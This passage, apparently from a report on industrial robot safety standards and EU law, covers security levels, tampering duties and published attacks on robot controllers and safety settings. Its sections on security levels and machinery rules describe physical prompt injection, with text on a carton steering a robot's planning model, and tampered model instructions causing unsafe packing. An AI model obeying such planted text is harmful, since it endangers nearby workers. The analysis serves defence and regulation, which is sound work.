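So "masked message" refers to a communication error, and a robot that meets clause 5.3.6 could still accept a forged message. Hartmann and colleagues' reading is understandable, since a false message may reach the controller in the same form whether a fault or a person produced it. But protection against deliberate forgery has to come from clause 5.1.16, where encryption depends on the threat assessment.

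### Robots outside ISO 10218

The standard covers robots in an industrial environment, which ISO defines as a workplace where the public has restricted access or is unlikely to be present. This includes warehouses and laboratories as well as factories. The standard excludes:

- medical and healthcare robots, and prosthetics
- consumer products
- service robots in places open to the public
- robots that lift or transport people
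- military and law enforcement robots
- underwater, airborne and space robots

These exclusions depend on the use as much as on the machine. If a supermarket used the packing cell's arm to bag groceries at a checkout, the standard would no longer cover it, even with the same hardware and software. For an arm on a driving base, the standard covers the arm but not the hazards of driving around. Robots that must balance have a separate standards project, ISO 25785-1.

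The 2025 edition also does not apply to robots made before it was published in February 2025. Industrial arms can stay in service for decades, which means many factories will keep using arms for which no threat assessment is required.

ISO 13482 covers some of the excluded service robots. Its 2014 edition applies to three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants such as powered exoskeletons, and machines that carry people. Like ISO 10218, it sets requirements for stopping, speed, force and the reliability of safety functions, but it has no clause on cybersecurity. A household robot could therefore meet this edition without anyone assessing who might take control of it. ISO has since set out to widen the standard to service robots in general.

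ISO 13482 has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions that would be useful for model-driven robots. It requires the designer to ensure that a wrong decision does not create an unacceptable risk. This is more relevant to the case of the drain cleaner in the baby food than a limit on speed or force is. However, the clause treats the wrong decision as the robot's own error, and the designer might not consider that somebody could provoke it.

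### Security levels, zones and conduits

The standards keep referring to IEC 62443 for the details of security. It grades protection by security level (SL), from 1 to 4, according to the attacker that a system must withstand:

- **SL 1** protects against casual or accidental violations, such as a technician who connects to the wrong arm.
- **SL 2** protects against deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
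- **SL 3** protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control systems.
- **SL 4** protects against attackers who have the same kind of skills but extensive resources and high motivation.

A factory rarely needs the same security level everywhere, so IEC 62443 divides it into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones). The owner sets a target level for each zone and conduit, then compares it with the level the products can provide and the level the installation achieves. A controller capable of SL 2 may achieve less if nobody has changed its default password.

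In the packing cell, the scanner, stop button and safety controller could form one zone. The arm's main computer, the camera and the planning model could form another, and the office network a third. Orders have to pass from the office to the planner, so the company can't cut that conduit, but it can allow orders through and block everything else, including changes to the safety settings.

A safety function in this cell therefore has both a performance level (PL) and a security level (SL), which are similar-looking scales that measure different things.

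| | Performance level (PL) | Security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | a to e | 1 to 4 |
| Basis for choosing it | How badly a person could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm | The means, resources, skills and motivation of the attacker |
| Applies to | One safety function | A zone, a conduit or a product |
| How a design meets it | A low enough PFH, a suitable layout and careful development | A set of security capabilities, with no failure rate |
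| What can make it out of date | A change in the machine or its use | Also a change in what attackers can do |

### Converting one level into the other

None of these standards contains a rule for converting a PL into an SL. The closest is in KAN's account of the final draft of ISO 10218, which the committee submitted for evaluation in 2022. Under that draft, SL 2 was generally adequate for parts of the control system that may affect safety, such as those for starting, stopping and changing the safety settings, and SL 1 was adequate for other parts.

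This gives SL 2 to a PL b function and a PL e function alike, so it is a default rather than a conversion from PL to SL. It is also unlikely to be binding, because the published Part 1 does not list IEC 62443 among the documents whose content counts as a requirement. The Analog Devices engineer, who helped write the standard, would have liked more emphasis on compliance with IEC 62443.

Converting a PL directly to an SL is difficult because the severity of an injury shows how much a successful attack would matter, but not who might attempt one. An old press with no network connection may need PL e and have no remote attackers, while a light arm in a university laboratory may need only PL b even though anyone on the internet might be able to reach it. The possible harm should still influence the choice of SL, and IEC 62443 includes consequences in its risk assessment, but the PL alone is not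 enough to determine the SL. The European project EN 50742 tries another approach, with a separate grade for how well each safety function must be protected from tampering.

For the packing cell, the draft's default would assign SL 2 to the speed limit, alongside its PL d. That seems reasonable against a bored employee who tries a few passwords, but less so against a technician who was dismissed last month. The technician may have little money and only simple tools, which suggests SL 2, but also expert knowledge of the arm and a strong motive, which suggest SL 3 or 4. Each level combines four attacker properties, and real attackers do not always fit one level on all four. SL 2 may also leave the problem of forged messages unsolved, since it lacks cryptographic protection in Kosmowski and colleagues' table.

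The right security level for the planning model is less clear. An integrator could reasonably count it among the "other parts" and assign it SL 1, because the safety controller limits the arm's movements whatever the model plans. But SL 1 covers only casual and accidental violations, and someone who deliberately changed the model's instructions could make the arm pack the drain cleaner with the baby food. If the choice of task can hurt someone, the planning model needs a higher level than SL 1.

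Even a high security level may not help against physical prompt injection, in which the model treats text in its surroundings, such as writing on a carton, as an instruction. Logins and encryption control who can connect to the system and protect messages from tampering. They don't prevent this attack, because the attacker never connects to the system and the camera's picture of the carton is accurate. A threat assessment under clause 5.1.16 could include this attack, but the measures that Hartmann and colleagues list for the clause would not stop it.

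### Separate or joint assessments

Three guidance documents are meant to connect the safety standards with IEC 62443. ISO/TR 22100-4 (2018) is for machine manufacturers who have done a risk assessment under ISO 12100 and need to know which security threats could undermine it. It does not cover people who physically defeat a safeguard, such as by taping down a door switch.

IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) is more specific. It covers safety and security objectives, security risk assessment, and countermeasures under headings such as authentication, use control and system integrity. These are the headings of IEC 62443, applied to the parts of a machine that carry out safety functions. According to the Analog Devices engineer, ISO 10218 refers to IEC TS 63074, which in turn relies on IEC 62443. A manufacturer may therefore have to consult all three documents to learn how to protect a speed limit.

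IEC TR 63069 (2019) deals most directly with how safety and security assessments should relate. It keeps them separate and sets out three principles: security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should not interfere with each other. Safety engineers then evaluate the safety functions assuming that the security measures work.

The engineer writes in ELE Times that including cybersecurity in safety standards is always controversial. The reasons for keeping safety and security assessments separate are largely practical. Safety engineers want a design to stay fixed once they have validated it, whereas security engineers may need to change the software within days of learning about a flaw. The two groups also have different training. Workers and inspectors should know a machine's hazards, but a list of its unrepaired security weaknesses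 could help an attacker. Important information can also be lost when both assessments are combined into one number, as the problems with the combined calculations showed.

The case for joining safety and security work is that each team can miss what the other knows. A security team working alone might rank the customer database above the robot's speed limit, not knowing that the limit protects somebody's hands. Safety engineers, for their part, might not realise that someone on the office network can reach the robot's settings. The two teams' remedies can also conflict. Locking the pendant after three wrong passwords protects the settings but might leave a technician unable to move the arm off a trapped colleague. Encryption can delay a message enough for the safety controller to treat it as lost and stop the arm, and workers tired of needless stops may look for a way around them.

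Malm and colleagues' arrangement still seems better, provided the exchange of findings is compulsory, because it keeps the specialists' methods intact and exposes the conflicts. The weak point is the assumption in IEC TR 63069 that the security measures work. This assumption lets the safety team calculate the PFH of the packing cell's speed limit without inventing an attack rate, but it also makes PL d depend on a password system that the team did not assess. If a researcher later publishes a flaw in that system, the calculation will still give PL d. The exchange therefore has to continue for as long as the cell is in use, so that the safety team learns when the assumption fails and can decide whether the worker should keep standing beside the arm.

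## Legal duties to protect robots from tampering

Companies can normally choose whether to follow a standard, even if it uses the word "shall". In the European Union, legislation sets the binding duties, and following a standard is one way to show that a machine meets them. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and adds duties to protect machines from tampering.

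These duties fall on the manufacturer of a machine that is new to the EU market. The manufacturer of the packing cell is usually the integrator, or the packing company if it builds the cell for its own use. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for the military or police, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment.

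A company that adds a planning model in 2027 to a packing cell it already owns may also avoid the new duties. The regulation treats a later change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for significant new protection, such as another scanner that requires changes to the safety control system. If the model only rearranges the same tested skills within the same limits, the company could argue that the change requires no new protection. If the change does require such a scanner, the company takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

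### Protection against corruption

Annex III of the regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9 deals with "corruption", which here means the accidental or intentional alteration of a machine's hardware, software or data.

Under the section's first requirement, connecting another device to the machine, on site or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. For example, the arm has to stay safe when a technician plugs a laptop into the packing cell or the company adds a label printer to its network.

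The manufacturer must then identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and adequately protect both them and the hardware that gives access to them. In the packing cell, the list of critical software and data would include the speed limit, the scanner's zones and the safety controller's program. An integrator who relies on the safety controller for all protection could leave the planning model off the list. But if the mixed orders include kitchen knives, and the integrator relies on the model to keep the robot from carrying one towards the worker, the model is critical too.

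The remaining duties concern records. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence when somebody, with or without permission, intervenes in its software, changes its configuration or tampers with the hardware that gives access to critical software. This evidence doesn't stop an attack, but it could help a technician discover that somebody changed the speed limit and when they did it.

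### Malicious attempts by third parties

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This is firmer than IEC 61508, which only recommends analysing such threats. However, the manufacturer judges what is foreseeable, and the duty applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding by themselves, the measures should be proportionate and limited to protecting safety.

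The regulation doesn't define "third parties". A stranger on the internet is clearly one, and a recently dismissed technician probably is too. It is less clear whether a current employee who raises the speed limit to finish early counts. But this gap matters little, since section 1.1.9 covers intentional corruption by anyone, and section 1.2.1 also forbids operators from changing settings or rules if doing so could lead to a hazardous situation.

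One recital suggests that authorities should treat a machine as non-compliant only under conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking into a robot is rarely lawful, so a manufacturer might argue that such attacks fall outside those conditions. A court would probably give priority to the binding text of the annex, because a literal reading of the recital would leave the duty to withstand malicious attempts with almost no effect.

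Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after delivery. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. The clause provides for the log only to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker could not use the clause to demand a copy.

### A defined task and movement space

In section 1.2.1, the regulation adds three requirements for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep these data for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times.

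It is unclear whether these rules cover a model-driven robot, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The model in the packing cell learned from data before delivery and does not change in use, so one can argue that it is not self-evolving. But the recitals contrast self-evolving systems with software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A planner that works out a new sequence for every order doesn't fit that description well either. A cautious manufacturer would assume that the rules apply, especially if it intends to retrain the model on data from the factory.

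If they do apply, the part of the rule about movement is fairly easy to satisfy with the safety controller's limits on working space. The part about tasks is much harder to satisfy, because those limits don't depend on the task.

If the manufacturer defines the task as "packing orders", the task includes packing drain cleaner with baby food and carrying a knife past the worker's face. A narrower definition could list the permitted skills, the objects the arm may handle, the places where it may put them and the combinations it must avoid. Such a list could work for the packing cell's planner, because the planner can only call fixed skills and a program can check each plan against the list.

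A VLA that follows any spoken request hardly has a defined task, because "whatever the user asks for" excludes nothing. The manufacturer would have to limit the requests or check the resulting actions before it could plausibly claim to comply, and either would remove some of the flexibility that customers buy such a robot for. A weaker reading would let the manufacturer define the task as broadly as it likes, provided its risk assessment covers everything in the definition. This seems unworkable in practice, because nobody can assess the risks of every sentence a person might say to a robot.

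The rule also makes no exception for attacks. If somebody uses text on a carton to manipulate the model's output and the arm does something outside its defined task, the control system has still caused the forbidden action.

### EN 50742 and the safety-related security level

The phrase "adequately protected" gives engineers little guidance, so the European standards body CENELEC is preparing EN 50742. The standard covers section 1.1.9 and the parts of section 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and the five-year log, but not the defined task and movement space. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the final draft was out for its final vote in October 2026. The details below come from *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft that CENELEC circulated for comment in December 2025, and may differ from the final text.

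The draft assumes that the manufacturer has already identified the machine's hazards under ISO 12100. According to IBF Solutions, the manufacturer then identifies the critical assets, analyses how someone could attack them, and gives each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3.

The threat analysis doesn't require the missing attack rate. The draft states that nobody can predict how likely someone is to try to exploit a vulnerability, so the likelihood of becoming a target must not affect the assessment. A manufacturer can't argue, for example, that no one would bother to attack a jar-packing robot. The assessment instead considers how likely an attempt is to succeed. The draft calls this the attack potential and suggests estimating it from the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. Industrial Cyber's article proposed much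 the same approach.

The attack potential and the severity of the possible injury then determine the level.

| Level | When it applies | Protection of software and settings | Protection of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | The safety system is completely isolated | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| SRSL1 | Low attack potential | Authentication and permission for changes; integrity check at start-up, for example by checksum | Integrity check |
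| SRSL2 | Moderate attack potential | As SRSL1, plus periodic integrity checks and a signature or equivalent check at installation | Integrity check |
| SRSL3 | Significant or critical attack potential, for example through an internet connection | Unique identities and specific privileges; cryptographic checks at start-up and during operation | Cryptographic protocol that rejects altered or replayed messages |

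If the possible injury is reversible, the manufacturer may choose SRSL1 for a moderate attack potential or SRSL2 for a significant one. This reduction doesn't apply to the packing cell's speed limit, because the arm at full speed could cause a permanent injury. If an attacker could reach the speed limit from the office network with some skill and a little luck, the attack potential might be moderate and the function would need SRSL2. If the planning model runs in the cloud and its internet connection also gives a path to the safety settings, SRSL3 is the safer choice. The integrator could instead block that path, which would often cost less.

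SRSL2 requires the receiver to verify the integrity of messages but doesn't require cryptography, so a plain checksum might comply, even though a forger can match it. The draft also requires authentication of people, programs and devices that can intervene in the machine, and a strict assessor might insist that this cover the scanner. But only SRSL3 clearly requires protection against forged messages.

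Manufacturers can either use the SRSL levels above (approach A) or follow three parts of IEC 62443 instead (approach B). Approach B requires a secure development process and a fixed set of security requirements, mostly at security level 2, with none for confidentiality. The draft treats both approaches as equally acceptable, but they may lead to different results. An internet-connected cell would need cryptographic message protection under approach A, whereas the level used in approach B did not include it in Kosmowski and colleagues' table. Approach B may still produce the better machine, because a careful development process prevents flaws that no list of features would catch. It is odd, though, that approach B's required security level doesn't rise with the machine's exposure.

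The draft's introduction also states that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". In this view, the moving arm is the hazard, the ISO 12100 assessment has already listed it, and an attacker can only defeat the protection. Ladkin argued that an intruder can create a hazard nobody had listed. The committee's view is defensible for a robot running a fixed program, because one could conceivably list everything the arm can do to a person. It is much less convincing for a robot that can pick up any object on the table. If the original assessment did not include the arm handing a worker a knife blade-first, the people doing the threat analysis under EN 50742 have no reason to look for it.

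The standard covers the machine's interfaces to outside services but not the services themselves, so a robot's planning model is outside its scope if it runs in the cloud. The log must record changes to safety settings, safety software, hazardous settings of the operator's display and software that shows safety instructions. Someone could therefore rewrite the planning model's standing instructions without creating an entry, unless the manufacturer had classified those instructions as safety-related. The log also does not have to include failed attempts that change nothing.

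EN 50742 will remain voluntary after publication. If the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers. Manufacturers who choose another method have to demonstrate compliance themselves. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported in October 2026 that the Commission expected to publish its first list under the new regulation before the end of the year. The list should include most existing machinery standards, possibly with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements. The Commission gave the example of a standard for rubber-rolling mills, which might be listed with restrictions on sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. ISO 10218 could be listed with similar restrictions, because its single clause on cybersecurity leaves so much to the manufacturer. The regulation's duties begin on 20 January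 2027 whether or not EN 50742 is ready.

### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems. Among other things, they require these systems to resist attacks specific to AI, such as manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Machinery Regulation does not mention such attacks. Until July 2026, the AI Act's rules were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

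The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. In exchange, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the high-risk rules for AI in other products.

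The main argument for the change is that two overlapping laws would burden manufacturers without making anyone safer. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. This matters because about 98% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized. Another argument is that people who know machines would apply the rules. Robot safety has suffered before from requirements written with office computers in mind.

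Workers can argue that this replaces a law with a promise. The required level of protection is supposed to be consistent with the AI Act, but the text that would provide it does not yet exist, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the supporting standards were late. Some protection also seems to have been lost. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The delegated acts do not have to reflect that duty, and it no longer applies directly to machinery. Trade unions have good reason to object, since the people working beside a robot arm have the most to lose from not knowing how it works.

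The change may make little difference to the packing cell's planner. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. For AI, the Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment only for self-evolving systems that perform safety functions. A learning camera system that detects people and stops the arm could qualify. A planner that only decides what to pack probably would not, and the Omnibus makes this clearer by stating that AI used solely for automation or efficiency does not perform a safety function. The planner, the model most exposed to deceptive text on a carton, could therefore fall outside the AI Act's protections with or without the change.

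### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation mostly concerns the state of a machine when the manufacturer sells it. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, also deals with flaws found after the sale. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes nearly every modern robot. It isn't limited to attacks that could injure someone, and it covers many household robots that the Machinery Regulation excludes.

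The manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks, sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings and protect against unauthorised access. It must also handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period. This period is normally at least five years, and longer if customers can expect to use the product for longer, which could be expensive for makers of long-lived industrial arms.

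Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting duties extend to products sold before the act took effect, so they cover robot arms that the new machinery rules do not. Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

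| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The act partly closes the gap that EN 50742 leaves around cloud services. A remote service counts as part of the product if the robot's manufacturer develops it and the robot needs it for one of its functions. A planning model rented from another company may not count, and many robot makers will probably rent one.

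Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that the telecommunications standards body ETSI had started the approval process for 17 of them. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first was published on 18 November 2026, about a year before most of the duties begin.

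### The United States

The United States has no counterpart to sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. Its main robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is the national version of ISO 10218:2025, so it includes the same cyber threat assessment, but manufacturers may sell a robot without following the standard. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. It can act against an employer under the general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and it may use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised. This duty falls on the company that uses the packing cell, which usually knows much less about the controller's weaknesses than the controller's manufacturer does.

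The Federal Communications Commission can more directly keep new models of products, from phones to humanoid robots, off the US market, but it does so to protect national security. Most devices with a radio need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and it refuses new authorisations for equipment on a list of national security risks. The list depends largely on who made the equipment or where it came from, so it doesn't address a robot from a trusted supplier whose speed limit anyone on the office network can change.

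## Attacks on industrial robot controllers and safety settings

Whether someone on the office network can change a robot's speed limit depends on where the robot stores the limit and which of its computers can write to it. The safety controller is supposed to stop the arm regardless of what the main computer commands. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether it still does so when an attacker controls the main computer, and one group of real attackers has broken into safety controllers. In the best-known cases, nobody defeated a relay circuit over a network, but several attacks changed protections implemented in software or stored as settings.

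### A compromised ABB controller

Quarta and colleagues did their 2017 experiments on an ABB IRB140, a six-axis arm that works in a cage and can carry 6 kilograms. They assumed an attacker who could reach the controller over a network but had no password. Flaws in the login system and network services let them take over the main computer. From there they could take over the pendant, because it accepted software from the main computer without checking that ABB had written it.

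They sorted what such an attacker could do into five classes, all of which could endanger people.

| What the attacker changes | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Settings that control how each joint corrects its position | The arm strays from its path, overshoots or presses too hard |
| Calibration of the joint sensors | A joint moves unexpectedly when the arm starts |
| The robot's program | The arm makes defective products |
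| The state displayed to the operator | The operator approaches an arm that only seems to be off |
| The robot's actual state | The arm goes into automatic mode without the operator's knowledge |

The researchers tried only some of these attacks on the robot. Halving one control setting for the first joint made the arm stray from a straight line by less than 2 millimetres, which would hardly hurt anyone but could ruin a part it was machining. They also altered the pendant so that it showed manual mode with the motors off when the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. For the most destructive attack, they prepared false calibration data that would force the joints past their limits, but they did not start the robot. A technician who normally operated it looked at the data and confirmed that it would cause damage, which is credible but weaker evidence than a test.

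None of these experiments changed the relay board that serves as the safety controller; the false display gets around it by misleading the worker. On a caged robot, a switch on the cage door should still stop the arm when the worker walks in. The packing cell has no door, so its worker would depend on the scanner. An emergency stop button might not help much, because an operator who trusts a false display would probably react too slowly to a sudden movement.

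The IRB140 also has a physical key switch for choosing between manual and automatic mode. ABB's YuMi, a robot designed to work beside people without a cage, has weaker protection because it switches modes in software. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its software that an attacker who controlled the pendant could switch the mode.

ABB confirmed the flaws and fixed or mitigated them. It defended the poor protection of stored passwords as intended, saying the login system was mainly for assigning roles and preventing mistakes, which is more a safety purpose than a security one.

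The researchers also searched services that index internet-connected devices for about two weeks and found 28 exposed robots from five makers. At least one ABB controller had its login system disabled. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to connect to any of the robots. The 80,000 exposed devices cited in press reports were industrial routers, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Hack Industrial Robot*. The count of 28 is probably too low even for 2017, since it covered only the largest makers and one type of network service. It also leaves out robots that an intruder could reach after breaking into a factory's internal network.

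### Safety settings on Universal Robots arms

In the same year, the security company IOActive directly attacked the safety limits of the UR3, UR5 and UR10, three arms that Universal Robots sold for work beside people. *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes how IOActive combined six flaws to replace the stored limits on speed, force and working space, and to disable the inputs for emergency buttons and sensors. The attacker again needed only network access.

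The integrator's safety password did not prevent this. The attack also left the checksum of the settings unchanged, so a technician who compared it with a written record would have noticed nothing. IOActive had to take over the main computer first, because ordinary commands over an industrial network protocol could not change the safety settings. Once it controlled that computer, no effective barrier protected the settings.

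With the limits removed, an attacker could swing the arm at will. IOActive cites research from a Montreal engineering school finding that even the UR5 is strong enough to fracture a skull at low speed. However, IOActive ran at least part of the demonstration on the manufacturer's simulator, which has no physical safety boards, so a real arm might not have responded to every change in the same way.

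Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, from the company's current manual, rates each safety function at PL d with a two-channel layout (category 3). If the boards accepted the new settings, the second channel would not help against this attack, because both channels would enforce the same false limit.

IOActive reported the flaws in January 2017. According to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, an update that Universal Robots released in May did not fix them. The flaws were still open when IOActive published the details. A Universal Robots manager said the company was aware of the report and constantly focused on improving its products. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that IOActive found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in total across six robot makers.

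### Flaws in robot programs

An attacker may not need to break into the controller if the customer's program accepts commands from anyone. In *Rogue Automation*, Maggi and Pogliani examined 100 publicly available robot programs and the programming languages of eight leading robot makers. Trend Micro (2020), the security company behind the study, announced the results in August 2020.

Many of these languages are decades old, yet they let a program read files, use the network and sometimes load further code while it runs. Robot controllers typically restrict only which programs may run, and a running program can do anything the language allows, whereas a phone app needs permission to use the microphone. Most of the 100 programs had flaws that could let an attacker control or disrupt the robot's movements. The worst flaws were in demonstration code, so the result doesn't show how many factories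 were at risk, although programmers do copy such code.

One program for Kuka robots received target positions over the network and moved the arm to them. An attacker on the same network could send false positions. Maggi and Pogliani tried this kind of attack on an arm in their laboratory. The safety system stopped the arm every time when it was configured correctly. After they deliberately misconfigured it, the arm hit an object and lost the tool from its end.

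This is the clearest evidence in these studies that safety functions can still work when a robot receives false movement commands, provided that nobody has changed the safety settings. It is encouraging for the packing cell, where a program on the controller must also receive the planner's instructions. However, each stop interrupted production.

The study also considered an attacker who compromises the integrator and hides malicious code in the programs it delivers. A factory that trusts its integrator would install that code itself. To show this was possible, Maggi and Pogliani wrote a disarmed program that could spread from one vulnerable robot to another under certain conditions.

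The makers could fix individual programs more easily than they could fix the programming languages. ABB removed a flawed app from its online store after a few hundred downloads, but copies continued to circulate on a forum. Replacing a language would force customers to rewrite programs that run their factories. Maggi and Pogliani therefore recommended separating networks, writing programs more carefully and keeping track of every program in use. They also built a scanner for known kinds of flaw.

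### Triton and the safety controller as a target

The attacks described above were demonstrations by researchers, but real attackers used the Triton malware in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware came from a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

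It targeted the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers, which shut equipment down in an emergency. The attackers moved from the office network through the industrial network to the safety system, and altered the controllers' software to gain remote control of them. They could then have prevented an emergency shutdown. But their software had bugs, several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into its safe state.

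The plant shut down twice, in June and August. An article reposted by InfoSec News reports that staff mistook the first shutdown for a mechanical glitch, and that the owners called in investigators only after the second. A safe stop caused by an attack can look just like one caused by a worn part. Anyone who used the plant's records in July to estimate failure rates would have counted an attack as a random hardware failure.

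The controllers had a physical key switch that should have made the attack much harder. According to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, nobody can reprogram the controller unless the key is in the "program" position, but at this plant the key was in that position during normal operation. The altered software responded to the attackers in any key position, so turning the key back would not have locked them out. Schneider released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that vulnerable older controllers were still in use.

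One lesson of Triton for robot makers is that a safety controller is a computer that an attacker may be able to reprogram. Zhu and colleagues describe a demonstration on a MiR-100, a mobile robot that transports goods in factories. Its dedicated safety computer still had its default password and was accessible through the robot's own Wi-Fi. A researcher could reprogram it so that the robot detected obstacles but did not stop for them, and could also disable the emergency stop. Unlike Triton, which required specialist knowledge of one controller model, this attack relied mostly on unchanged default passwords. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

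An attacker can make a robot dangerous just by disabling its safety function, so ICS-CERT's main reassurance about Triton applies less well to robots. ICS-CERT pointed out that a safety system does not run the plant, so disabling it does no harm while everything else works correctly. To cause harm, an attacker would also have to make the process itself dangerous. In the packing cell, the arm moves fast whenever the worker is away, and only the scanner and safety controller slow it down when the worker returns. If an attacker disables that function, the arm can injure the worker while running its ordinary packing program.

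A failed shutdown at a petrochemical plant could kill many people at once, while a single robot arm can reach only those beside it. But a factory may have dozens of identical arms with the same flaw.

### Fixed, protected and editable limits

These cases suggest asking who can change each limit, and from where, as well as which computer enforces it. On the Universal Robots arms, an attacker could use the main computer to edit the settings that defined a limit, even if that limit was rated PL d.

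| Where the limit is | Example | What happened | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in hardware | Relay board of the ABB IRB140 | The experiments did not change it | Hard to adapt to a new task |
| Held in a protected safety controller | Triconex controller with a key switch | Attackers changed its software while the key allowed programming | Staff must unlock it for changes and lock it again |
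| Stored as editable settings | Universal Robots arms in 2017 | IOActive changed the limits through the main computer | Changes are easy for an intruder too |

Hardware offers the best protection against a remote attacker, who can't rewire a relay or fit a stronger motor. But a relay can only switch something on or off. It can cut the power when the scanner detects a person, but it can't by itself enforce a lower speed limit for the gripper near the table than elsewhere. The packing cell needs limits that somebody can adjust when the company moves the table.

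A safety controller seems the best place for those limits, if its protection includes something a remote attacker can't operate, such as a key. ICS-CERT cautioned that plants may need to reprogram their safety systems often, which makes it hard to leave the key in the safe position. This is less of a problem for the packing cell, whose safety limits might change only once a year even though its orders change daily. The FBI also recommends an alarm on the operator's screen whenever the key is in the program position. If all of this failed, a mechanical stop would still keep the arm from reaching the worker's chair.

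Separation alone does not protect a safety computer. The MiR-100's safety computer had its own hardware and program, but anyone who knew the default passwords could replace that program.

### Newer controllers and old flaws

The 2017 findings describe the products of that time. ABB's current robots can have a separate safety controller, and ABB's manual, *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), covers a "protected basic configuration". But many older machines are probably still in use. Steger, Markis and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Robot-Collaboration*, say that industrial equipment stays in service for 5 to 20 years and that its owners rarely install updates, which may require the manufacturer's approval or help. Quarta and colleagues add that owners fear downtime and new bugs.

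Newer controllers also have serious flaws. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), a security notice from May, describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of the company's arms. If a customer had enabled a certain remote-control service, an attacker who could reach it over the network could run commands on the controller's operating system without a password. The company rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 5.25.1. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory, *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), three days after the notice. Neither organisation knew of any attacks using the flaw at the time.

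Universal Robots said that company firewalls normally keep its arms off the open internet. But Vera Mens, the researcher at the security company Claroty who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek that factory networks often lack internal barriers, so an intruder might easily get in and then take over a whole fleet (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*). She also warned that control of a single arm could endanger people.

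The danger depends on whether the attacker could change the safety settings as well as the arm's movements, which the company's notice does not address. If the attacker could not change the settings, the arm should stop at its limits, as it did in Maggi and Pogliani's first test; otherwise, the result could resemble IOActive's attack. Owners need this information to decide whether they can safely wait until the next maintenance day to install the update.

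### Which ISO 10218:2025 clauses would have applied

The 2025 edition does not cover robots made before February 2025, so it did not apply to any of the older cases. The table shows what the edition would have required in those cases.

| Case | Most relevant clause | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| ABB controller, 2017 | Part 1, 5.1.16 (cyber threat assessment) | The controller already had a login system, but it was flawed |
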